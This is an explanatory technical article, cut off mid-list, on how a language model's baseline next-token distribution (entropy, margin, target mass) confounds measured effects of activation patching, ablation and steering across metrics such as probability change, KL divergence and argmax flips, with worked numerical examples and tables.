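# Baseline output entropy as a confound in measuring interventions on language models

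## Interventions, outputs and why the starting distribution matters

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and much of their evidence comes from intervention experiments. A researcher changes some of the numbers a language model computes while processing a prompt, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how much the output changes. A large change in the output counts as evidence that those numbers matter for the behaviour being studied, and a small one as evidence that they do not.

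How much an intervention changes a language model's output also depends on the baseline distribution, which is the model's probability distribution over possible next words before the intervention. On some prompts nearly all the probability is on one word, and on others it is spread over many. An intervention that substantially changes an evenly spread distribution can leave a concentrated one almost unchanged, so the same internal change can produce very different measured effects in two experiments.

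### From prompt to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models split text differently, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers then revises the vectors. Researchers call the vector at a given layer and position an activation. They also use the term for intermediate values inside a layer, including those of single neurons. The residual stream is the running vector at one position, from the first layer to the last.

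Each layer has two parts, and both work by addition. Attention collects information from the same and earlier positions and adds a result to the residual stream. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, computes a further update from each position's own vector and adds that. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the whole process into a single sum:

final vector = starting vector + the attention and MLP updates of every layer

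The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that Barez and colleagues treat as a roughly constant factor for any one input. Interventions are convenient because the terms are added together. A researcher can replace, delete or add a term, and the later layers recompute from there.

At the last position an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

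pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little. The difference between two tokens' logits is more informative because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A token that leads another by 1 logit is 2.7 times as probable, and one that leads by 6 logits is about 400 times as probable. Many experiments therefore measure a logit difference, the logit of one named answer minus the logit of another.

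### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model had on a different prompt. In a standard example used by Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs both prompts, saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one saved activation in place of the original. Their paper opens with a demonstration on a slightly longer prompt, where copying the layer-20 vector at "Tower" is enough to change "Rome" to "Paris". When the output doesn't change, Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the relevant information was elsewhere in the network. That inference holds only if a change of ordinary size could have altered the answer, which depends on the baseline.

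The results of a patching experiment depend on which prompt supplies the activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model processes the landmark, while patching in activations from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where it processes the language of the prompt.

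Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt (resampling). In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) discusses an example published by the interpretability company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Ablating 18 selected neurons changes the answer to "Simba" and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Ablating 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

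The effect of an intervention depends heavily on the replacement value. Yavuz zeroed 12 selected neurons in a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two-option questions about capital cities, and the logit difference between the right and wrong options fell by 27%. Replacing the same neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values barely vary between questions. Zeroing had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal contained information about the particular city.

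Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives an example from code safety, in which v is a layer's average activation over safe prompts minus its average over malicious ones. Adding αv to h on a new prompt, such as a question about executing a harmful command, pushes the response towards a safe answer. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of steering on each prompt by subtracting the unsteered logit difference from the steered one. It also counts the prompts on which steering moves the logit difference the wrong way.

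### Entropy, margin and target mass

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 11.5 nats for 100,000 tokens.

The margin is the logit of the top token minus the logit of the runner-up. It is the distance, in logits, that an intervention has to close before a different token comes out on top. (Usage varies. Yavuz applies the word to the correct answer's logit minus that of one chosen alternative, which is strictly a logit difference.)

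Target mass is the total baseline probability of the tokens an experiment is about. In an experiment comparing "Rome" with "Paris", the two tokens might have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 on one prompt, and 0.006 and 0.002 on another where the most likely continuation is "the" or "a". The logit difference is 1.1 on both prompts, but the target mass is 0.8 on the first and 0.008 on the second. Moving probability between the two cities therefore affects tokens that make up most of the next-token distribution on the first prompt, but less than one per cent of it on the second.

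Two distributions with nearly the same entropy can have very different margins, meaning the logit gap between the top two tokens, even though entropy is often used as shorthand for confidence. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and the margin is 0. If it instead gives 0.9 to one token and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among 40 others, each gets 0.0025. The entropy is then 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 5.99 = 0.694 nats, but the margin is ln(0.9/0.0025), or about 5.9 logits.

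The even split and the peaked distribution have almost the same entropy. Yet any nudge settles the answer in the even split, while a rival in the peaked distribution needs a 360-fold gain relative to the leader to catch up. A researcher who matches prompts on entropy alone may therefore still be comparing answers that change easily with answers that rarely change. The margin between the top two tokens doesn't determine the entropy either, since a thousand tokens at 0.001 each have a margin of 0, like the even split, but an entropy of 6.9 nats.

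### One change, different starting points

An intervention that adds 2 to one token's logit and leaves the others unchanged affects the two distributions very differently. In the even split, that token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88, a gain of 38 percentage points. In the peaked distribution, one of the 40 minor tokens rises from 0.0025 to 0.018, a gain of under 2 points. Only in the even split does the boosted token become clearly the most likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by roughly 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the baseline.

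A theoretical result from Taimeskhanov and colleagues isolates the baseline's effect. Their simplified model multiplies an activation h by a matrix W to get the logits, so adding a steering vector v at strength α changes the logits from Wh to Wh + αWv. The added term does not contain h, so every prompt receives the same shift in logits. As α grows, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall, but the strength at which they peak still varies from prompt to prompt. In this model, only the baseline can account for that variation. Real transformers usually have more layers between the steering site and the logits, so the shift can also vary between prompts, and the two sources of variation mix.

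Yavuz's measurements on real models show a similar but less clean pattern. Yavuz took two-step questions like the Lion King riddle, patched 12 neurons with activations from the question's first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), and checked whether the preferred answer shifted to the intermediate one, in this case from "Scar" to "Simba". Across three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, 32 pairs of question and model qualified. All 15 pairs whose logit difference began below 4 flipped, as did 13 of the 17 that began at 4 or above. The four that did not flip all began at 4.6 or more. A patch can move the logit difference a long way without causing a flip, so these four results don't show that the neurons have no effect on those questions.

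Yavuz also used these data to ask whether two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons could each flip the answer alone, which would suggest redundancy. They could in 13 of the 15 pairs with a starting gap below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 flipped pairs that started higher. The network may be more redundant when it is less confident, but a low starting gap also makes it easier for any handful of neurons to reach the threshold, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and so calls the finding exploratory. Yavuz also notes that "margins and chains are confounded", because the facts, neurons and starting confidence all change from one question to the next.

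### Effect modifier or confounder

Epidemiologists distinguish effect modification from confounding. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, call a variable an effect modifier when the size of an effect differs across the variable's levels. In an example from the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, an exposure triples the rate of an outcome in men and raises it by half in women. Sex modifies the effect, and both estimates can be correct. Confounding, by contrast, is a bias. It can arise when the exposure and the outcome share a cause that the study has not controlled for, so that the study attributes the shared cause's effect to the exposure.

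When a researcher runs the same prompt with and without an intervention, the weights and the baseline are the same in both runs, so the difference in output is the effect of the intervention. Epidemiologists can't make this comparison, because a patient can't both take and not take a drug on the same occasion. With a language model, the only source of error in the comparison is numerical (Yavuz repeated some measurements under different computing settings and found discrepancies of at most 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model). For a single prompt, the baseline therefore modifies the effect but does not confound it.

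Baseline entropy can confound comparisons between interventions. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, matters more. The researcher tests head A on prompts with evenly split answer probabilities and head B on prompts with peaked ones, and each head adds exactly 2 logits to a rival answer. Head A raises that answer's probability by 38 percentage points, while head B raises it by less than 2. If the prompts were swapped, the ranking would reverse. The baseline is a confounder in the ordinary sense because the assignment of prompts determined both which head the researcher tested and how far the output could move.

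*Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies* gives an example of how large such a distortion can be. Heart disease affects 200 of 1,000 smokers and 50 of 1,000 non-smokers, so smokers have four times the risk. But 900 of the smokers follow a certain diet, compared with only 100 of the non-smokers, and dieters in this example have far more heart disease. Smoking multiplies the risk by 1.03 among dieters and by 1.86 among everyone else. Diet therefore confounds the crude comparison, and because the two ratios differ, it also modifies the effect of smoking. Baseline confidence can likewise be both a confounder and an effect modifier.

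Whether a variable modifies an effect also depends on the scale. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example in which treatment raises the average outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The treatment adds 5 in both groups, so group does not modify the effect on the difference scale. It does on the ratio scale, because the outcome doubles in the first group and rises by a third in the second. Similarly, heads A and B have equal effects in logits but very different effects in probability. Measuring effects in logits removes the discrepancy only if an intervention shifts the logits by the same amount at every baseline, which is not guaranteed in real networks.

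Two components tested on the same prompt at the same output position share a baseline, so this confound does not affect the comparison between them. Baselines can differ in comparisons across prompts or output positions, across layers tested on different prompt sets, or across components measured with different patches already in place. They can also differ between models, though the word "confounder" fits more loosely there, because a model's confidence comes from the same training as its internals and so is hardly an outside cause. A gap between two models' measured effects may still reflect either their internal mechanisms or merely their starting distributions.

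Averaging over many prompts does not solve the problem by itself, because the average depends on the mix of baselines in the prompt set. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interventions support claims about a behavioural metric over a set of prompts. If half the prompts in that set are even splits and half are peaked, the 2-logit push yields a mean gain of about 20 percentage points, which describes neither half. The problem also affects scores that compare effects on different sets of prompts, such as specificity, which Barez and colleagues define as a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by its summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If the metric is a probability and the control prompts have near-certain answers, the control effects shrink and the score rises even though the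 component does the same thing.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, use the term "metric sufficiency" for the assumption that the metric reflects the causal property of interest. A comparison across unequal baselines can violate this assumption even when every measurement is correct. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims.

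## What each metric registers at different levels of confidence

Given the baseline distribution and the change an intervention makes to each logit, a researcher can calculate every output metric exactly, without another run of the model. Five metrics are in common use: the change in an answer's probability, the change in its log-probability, the change in a logit difference, the argmax flip (a change in which token is the most probable), and the KL divergence. For a baseline distribution p and a distribution q after the intervention, the KL divergence is

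KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, so "KL" alone means the baseline-first version above until the two directions are compared at the end.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Let d be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The softmax then reduces to the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

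p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Differentiating with respect to d gives the slope of the curve:

slope = exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d))² = p(1 − p)

When the probability of "yes" is p, a small change Δ in the logit difference changes that probability by about p(1 − p)Δ. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and is only 0.0099 at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. Increasing the logit difference by 0.1 therefore raises the probability by about 2.5 percentage points if it starts at 50 per cent, but by only about 0.1 points if it starts at 99 per cent.

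When an answer's logit rises by a small amount Δ, its log-probability rises by about (1 − p)Δ, because a small change in ln p is the change in p divided by p. The log-probability of an improbable answer therefore rises by nearly the full Δ, while that of a near-certain answer hardly moves. This makes the measured effect depend on which answer a researcher tracks. If the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.99 and an intervention adds 1 logit to the only other answer, the other answer's log-probability rises by 0.98 and the correct answer's falls by 0.017.

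Real models can follow the sigmoid closely. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes/no questions about whether it would say certain statements, some of them typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic persona. They steered the model towards each persona at a range of strengths, and varied the baseline by putting up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. The log-odds of the persona's answer (d) rose roughly in a straight line with steering strength, so the probability followed a sigmoid. With many examples in the prompt, the model already gave the persona's answer almost every time, and the probability stayed near its ceiling at every steering strength. A formula that adds the effects of steering and examples in log-odds predicted held-out probabilities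 with a correlation of 0.98. However, they fitted the formula to averages over many questions, so the fit doesn't show that steering shifted every question's logit difference equally.

### The full vocabulary

With a full vocabulary, an intervention changes the logit of each token i by some amount δᵢ. The new probabilities are

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(δᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(δⱼ)

For small logit changes δᵢ, the probability of token i changes by about pᵢ(δᵢ − δ̄), where δ̄ = Σⱼ pⱼδⱼ is the average logit change weighted by baseline probability. A token gains probability only if its logit change exceeds this average. When the intervention changes only one token's logit, the formula again reduces to p(1 − p)Δ. The yes/no results therefore hold for any single token, with "no" standing for the rest of the vocabulary combined.

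Substituting q into the definition of KL gives an exact expression:

KL(p‖q) = ln Σⱼ pⱼ exp(δⱼ) − Σⱼ pⱼδⱼ

For small changes the first term is approximately δ̄ plus half the variance of the logit changes. The second term cancels δ̄, which leaves

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ(δᵢ − δ̄)²

KL is therefore about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its baseline probability. In matrix notation, this is ½ δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ, where δ is the vector of logit changes, p is the vector of baseline probabilities, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of p on its diagonal.

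The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, which measures how sensitive the output distribution is to small changes in the logits. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the rate at which a sampled token's log-probability changes with each logit. That rate is 1 − pᵢ for the sampled token's own logit and −pⱼ for every other logit. Multiplying these rates in pairs and averaging over the tokens the model might sample gives diag(p) − ppᵀ.

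If a single token's logit changes by Δ, the formula becomes ½p(1 − p)Δ². KL contains the same p(1 − p) factor as the probability change, but depends on the square of the logit change. The square arises because KL is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its slope there is also zero (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026, *Jacobian Scopes*). Halving a weak intervention halves its effect on probability and quarters its KL.

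The baseline weights also explain why target mass matters. "Rome" and "Paris" had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 on one of the two earlier prompts, and 0.006 and 0.002 on the other. Adding 1 to the logit of "Paris" reduces Rome's lead from 1.1 to 0.1 logits on both. The probability of "Paris" rises by 20 percentage points on the first prompt, with a KL of 0.095 nats, but by only a third of a percentage point on the second, with a KL of 0.0014 nats.

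The quadratic formula also works when the change is made to a network's intermediate activations. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) perturbed these activations, used derivatives to estimate how the logits would move, and compared the predicted KL with the measured one. The prediction was good for perturbations of moderate size, large enough to produce a measurable KL. For cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability of the token that came next in the text, a linear term dominated instead. At almost every layer, perturbations along output-sensitive directions produced a KL orders of magnitude larger than perturbations of equal length along insensitive ones. Two interventions of the same size in activation space can therefore affect the logits very differently, even from the same baseline.

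### When the top token changes

Let t be the most probable token before the intervention. Another token k overtakes it when k's new logit is higher than t's new logit, that is, when

δₖ − δₜ > zₜ − zₖ

The right-hand side is how far token k starts behind the leader. This gap is smallest for the runner-up, where it equals the margin. A flip therefore requires some token to gain more than the margin on the leader. A gain just above the margin is enough for the runner-up, but lower-ranked tokens need more.

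Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state this condition and a guarantee that follows from it. No flip can occur if the margin is more than twice the largest change in any logit, because the top token's logit can fall by at most that change and any other token's logit can rise by at most the same amount.

Their experiment is a natural test of how much the margin matters. They ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats that round differently, always choosing the most probable token. Rounding acts as a small accidental intervention, typically changing each logit by about 0.026 in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. TinyLlama's two outputs diverged on 59 of 100 school mathematics problems, and in 30 of those cases the top two tokens were exactly tied at the point of divergence. Matched cases without a divergence had a median margin of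 5.9 logits. The margin largely separated flips from non-flips, whereas the rounding error accumulated in the earlier layers was about the same in both groups. A rule that compares the margin with the change in the gap between the top two tokens classified 88 to 89 per cent of steps correctly. Deliberate interventions vary much more than rounding errors in size and direction, so the margin alone should predict their flips less well.

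A flip records only whether the logits crossed a threshold. If a yes/no logit difference starts at −10 and an intervention adds 9.9, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.00005 to 0.475 without a flip. If the difference starts at −1, adding 1.1 is enough to flip the answer. For the same reason, a patch that removes half of a logit difference can flip almost no predictions, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out.

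Multiplying every logit by the same positive factor cannot cause a flip at any baseline, because it preserves the order of the logits, but it does make the distribution more or less concentrated. Liu and colleagues show that the length of the final hidden vector acts as such a factor, and that entropy falls as the factor grows. If an intervention triples both logits of a yes/no answer that starts at a difference of −1, the difference becomes −3, the probability of "yes" falls from 0.27 to 0.05 and KL is 0.27 nats, but the top answer is still "no".

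### One push from five starting points

Suppose an intervention raises the logit of "yes" by 3 and leaves "no" unchanged. The exact results depend on the baseline logit difference as follows.

| Baseline logit difference | Probability of "yes", before → after | Rise in probability | Rise in log-probability | KL (nats) | Change in logit difference | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 → 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 3.00 | 0.0007 | 3 | No |
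| −5 | 0.007 → 0.12 | 0.11 | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3 | No |
| −1 | 0.27 → 0.88 | 0.61 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 3 | Yes |
| +1 | 0.73 → 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 3 | No |
| +5 | 0.993 → 0.9997 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 3 | No |

The probability rises about 700 times as much from a starting logit difference of −1 as from −10, and the KL divergence is about 1,400 times as large. The change in logit difference is the same in every row only because the example fixes that change at 3.

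The metrics also rank the starting points differently. The push has a larger effect from +5 than from −10 when measured by probability or KL, but when measured by log-probability it has almost no effect from +5 and its largest effect from −10. A researcher who compared two components on prompts with these two baselines could therefore reverse their order of importance by changing the metric. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that probability and logit difference gave different results for real patches.

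Whether the answer flips depends on the direction of the push as well as the size of the margin. From −1, the push exceeds the margin of 1 and reverses the answer. From +1, the margin is the same size, but the push strengthens the answer that is already on top. The answer doesn't flip from −10 because the push is too small to close the gap, and it doesn't flip from +5 because the answer being pushed was already ahead.

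*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves that KL is never more than a quarter of the sum of the squared logit changes, however large they are, because no eigenvalue of the softmax Fisher matrix can exceed ½, whatever the baseline. Since only relative changes matter, a 3-logit push toward "yes" is equivalent to adding 1.5 to "yes" and subtracting 1.5 from "no", so KL is at most ¼ × (1.5² + 1.5²) = 1.125 nats. The push produces about 90 per cent of that maximum when the "yes" logit starts 1 below the "no" logit, but less than a thousandth of it when the "yes" logit starts 10 below. A large KL therefore establishes that the logits changed substantially, but a small KL is only weak evidence that they changed little.

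### Flat distributions

When there are only two possible answers, as in the yes/no table, uncertain baselines are sensitive and confident ones are not. This pattern does not hold for a large vocabulary.

When 50,000 tokens have nearly equal logits, each has a probability of about 0.00002, and the entropy is 10.8 nats, close to the maximum. Raising one token's logit by 3 increases its probability to 0.0004 and produces a KL of 0.0003 nats. Both effects are even smaller than those in the −10 row, where the baseline entropy is only 0.0005 nats. For a push on a single token, the probability change and KL depend on that token's baseline probability, not on how the remaining probability is distributed.

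The argmax does flip, however, because the margin in a nearly flat distribution is close to 0 and an increase of 3 logits far exceeds it. A researcher who always takes the most probable token will therefore get the raised token every time, but one who samples from the distribution will get it about once in 2,500 attempts. The intervention would count as a complete success if scored by argmax flips, but would show almost no effect if scored by probability or KL.

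Flat distributions are still very sensitive to broad changes. If an intervention raises half of the 50,000 logits by 3, that half's combined probability goes from 0.50 to 0.95 and KL is 0.86 nats, the same as when one side of an evenly split yes/no answer is raised by 3 logits. Each raised token's probability goes only from 0.00002 to 0.00004.

Undirected changes follow a similar rule. Suppose an intervention adds independent random noise with standard deviation s to every logit. Averaging the small-change formula over the noise gives an expected KL of

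½s²(1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²)

The sum Σᵢ pᵢ² is the probability that two independent samples from the baseline are the same token. It is near 0 for a flat distribution and near 1 for a peaked one. With s = 0.5, the expected KL is about 0.125 nats for a flat baseline, but roughly 0.0003 nats for one that gives a single token a probability of 0.999. Real interventions fall between changing one token's logit and adding independent noise to every logit, because the logits of related tokens tend to move together.

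Changes in probability and KL depend on how much baseline probability lies on the tokens whose logits move relative to the others, while argmax flips depend on the margin between the top two logits. Baseline entropy is therefore not a general measure of sensitivity. On a high-entropy prompt, KL can be insensitive to a targeted intervention but highly sensitive to random noise, while the argmax can change easily under either.

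### Where the small-change formulas fail

The p(1 − p) rule and the variance formula for KL are accurate only for small pushes, and many interventions are much larger. From a logit difference of −10, the p(1 − p) rule predicts that a 3-logit push will raise the probability of "yes" by 0.00014, but the true rise is six times that. From +5, the rule predicts a rise of 0.020, which is about three times the true rise. The errors have opposite signs because the rule uses the slope at the starting point, and the sigmoid gets steeper from −10 towards an even split (20 times as steep after 3 logits) but flatter above +5.

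Adding more terms to the approximation does not always help. Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, studies this problem for training steps, but the mathematics of the softmax is the same. For two answers with logit difference d, the Taylor series of the softmax's log-normaliser (the logarithm of the sum in its denominator) converges only for changes smaller than

√(d² + π²) logits

At an even split, the series for KL converges only for pushes up to 3.14 logits, and beyond that extra terms can make the approximation worse. At d = −10 the limit is 10.5 logits, so for a 3-logit push the series reaches the right answer with enough terms, but the leading term alone gives 0.0002 nats, against a true value of 0.0007. Neither limit need matter in practice to someone who has the logits from both runs, because the exact KL is just as easy to compute.

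A second source of error is that the logits may not move in proportion to the intervention. Bigelow and colleagues found a roughly linear effect on log-odds for steering strengths between −3 and 3 on three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on two others. They restricted their main analysis to such ranges because stronger steering no longer moved behaviour consistently in one direction.

Early-layer interventions can show a different kind of non-linearity. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved an activation near the start of GPT-2 towards a different activation in 100 equal steps. The final layer's activations changed slowly at first and then abruptly, with the steepest change at step 41 on average when the target was an activation from another prompt, and at step 52 when it was a random point with similar statistics.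 They measured distance between final-layer activations because KL plots tend to obscure this pattern. KL grows with the square of a small change, so it would start flat even if every logit moved in a straight line. A flat start in KL is therefore not by itself evidence that the network resists small perturbations.

### Why stronger steering can lower a token's probability

The weighted average in the small-change formula also explains the rise and fall of token probabilities in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. The model divides the vocabulary into separate concepts and assumes that training has reproduced the probabilities in the data perfectly. Steering towards a target concept at strength α then adds αM(z), plus a constant shared by all tokens, to the logit of token z. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in contexts that express the target concept minus its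 average in contexts that do not.

As α increases, the probability of token z changes at the rate

p(z) × (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M under the current, steered distribution. The token gains while its M(z) is above the average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average keeps rising. Once it passes M(z), the token starts to lose. Only the tokens with the very highest M rise throughout, and those with the lowest fall throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it.

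The baseline can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose steering adds 0, α and 2α to the logits of tokens A, B and C, whose baseline probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 on one prompt and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 on another. B's probability peaks at 0.32 on both prompts, but at α = 2.25 on the first and α = 0.46 on the second. A researcher who tests only α = 2 would see B's probability rise by 22 percentage points on the first prompt and fall by 14 on the second, even though the logit difference between B and A rises by exactly 2 on both.

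In the theory, the total probability of all the target concept's tokens rises along a sigmoid without this reversal, even while most of the individual tokens are past their peaks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and found the peaks across models and concepts. To estimate the probability of a concept, they generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and had another language model judge whether each one contained the concept. The resulting curves were mostly sigmoidal. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most probable token and the text degenerated.

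In their simplified model, the average increase in cross-entropy caused by steering equals the average KL from the unsteered distribution to the steered one. Near α = 0, this increase grows as α² times half the average variance of M, which matches the second-order formula. Measurements on a million tokens of web text showed the predicted U shape around zero, then a plateau at large strengths.

The plateau comes from the normalisation step just before the unembedding, which the simplified model leaves out. Normalisation rescales the residual stream to a fixed size, so a very large steering vector makes up almost all of the result. The logits then approach values that depend on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt, so every prompt ends at almost the same output distribution. At extreme strengths, differences between prompts in probability change or KL therefore come almost entirely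 from their baseline distributions.

### The two directions of KL, and Jensen–Shannon divergence

For small changes, KL(baseline‖after) and KL(after‖baseline) are both about half the weighted variance of the logit changes. For larger changes, they can differ greatly, especially when the baseline is confident. According to *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), KL(baseline‖after) is large when the intervention takes probability away from tokens that were likely before it, and KL(after‖baseline) is large when the intervention gives probability to tokens that were very unlikely before it.

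Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric alternative. It is the mean of the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two, and it never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The three measures respond to increasingly strong pushes towards "yes" from a yes/no baseline of −10 as follows.

| Push (logits) | Probability of "yes" afterwards | KL(baseline‖after) | KL(after‖baseline) | Jensen–Shannon |
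|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 4.31 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.69 |
| 30 | over 0.99999 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.69 |

When the baseline puts almost all of its probability on one token, KL(baseline‖after) is approximately minus the logarithm of that token's new probability, so it hardly depends on which tokens receive the rest. After the 10-logit push, "no" still has a probability of 0.5, so the value is close to ln 2. KL(after‖baseline) also depends on which tokens gain probability. It is six times as large here because half of the probability is now on an answer that began at 0.00005.

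An exact formula in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains the gap between the directions. Imagine applying the logit changes gradually, so that a fraction τ of them is in place at each moment, and let V(τ) be the variance of the full logit changes weighted by the probabilities at that moment. Then

KL(after‖baseline) = ∫₀¹ τ V(τ) dτ

The same derivation gives KL(baseline‖after), with (1 − τ) in place of τ. KL(after‖baseline) gives most weight to the variance near the end of the change, and KL(baseline‖after) to the variance near the start. When the baseline is confident, the variance starts close to zero and grows as the distribution evens out, so KL(baseline‖after) gives most weight to the stretch where the logit changes have the least effect.

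KL in either direction and Jensen–Shannon divergence are all insensitive to modest pushes from a confident baseline. The 3-logit push produces at most 0.0019 nats on any of the three measures. For small changes, Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of KL, or an eighth of the weighted variance, so it shrinks with p(1 − p) in the same way. For large pushes, Jensen–Shannon divergence stops distinguishing between interventions. Pushes of 20 and 30 logits both give 0.69 nats, while KL(baseline‖after) doubles from 10 to 20, although the probability of "yes" differs by less than 0.0001 between the two pushes.

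Published papers differ in which direction of the KL divergence they use. Liu and colleagues and Mudarisov and colleagues put the baseline distribution first, whereas *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* puts the steered distribution first. For the 10-logit push, the divergence is 0.69 nats in one direction and 4.31 nats in the other.

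## Why logit differences also depend on the baseline

The logit difference avoids the distortion that the softmax adds to probabilities and KL, but researchers usually intervene on an activation, and the rest of the network determines how the logits change. Four mechanisms can make that change depend on the baseline logit difference: the normalisation step before the unembedding, neurons that regulate confidence, later components that compensate for an ablation and, in some models, a cap on the logits.

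### Final normalisation

Layer normalisation is a roughly constant factor for one input only as long as nobody intervenes. An intervention changes the vector that the model normalises, so the factor can change too. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, write the last step of a typical model as

logits = W · G h / rms(h)

Here h is the residual stream after the last layer, G is a fixed set of learned multipliers and W is the unembedding matrix. The size of h, written rms(h), is the square root of its average squared entry. The logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" is then

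D = r·h / rms(h)

where r is the readout direction, found by subtracting the "no" row of W from the "yes" row and applying the multipliers in G. If an intervention adds a vector v to h, the new logit difference is

D′ = g × (D + r·v / rms(h)), with g = rms(h) / rms(h + v)

The second term in the brackets is how much v pushes towards "yes" or "no". If v has no component along r, that term is zero and D′ = gD. Every logit difference between "yes" and "no" then shrinks in proportion to how much v enlarges the residual stream.

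Suppose v doubles the size of the residual stream, so that g is 0.5. Logit differences of −10, −2 and +8 become −5, −1 and +4, which are changes of +5, +1 and −4. Shrinkage alone can't flip an answer, because g is positive. But the intervention looks like a push towards "yes" on questions where the model was confident of "no", and towards "no" where it was confident of "yes", even though v doesn't push towards either answer. If most of the test questions have "no" as their confident answer, the average change is positive, and a researcher could easily conclude that v carries a "yes" signal. Experiments that inject a concept and then ask the model whether it notices anything are open to this error.

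This effect is small unless v is large relative to h. If v is at right angles to h, it must be 1.73 times as long as h for h + v to be twice as long as h. At the same angle, g is 0.71 if v and h are equally long, and 0.98 if v is a fifth as long as h. If v partly opposes h, h + v can be shorter than h, and logit differences then grow instead of shrinking.

The derivation makes several assumptions:

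- Nothing between the intervention and the final normalisation responds to v. This is true only for interventions after the last layer. Attention and MLP blocks normalise their own inputs as well, so a large vector added early also dilutes what the later layers read.
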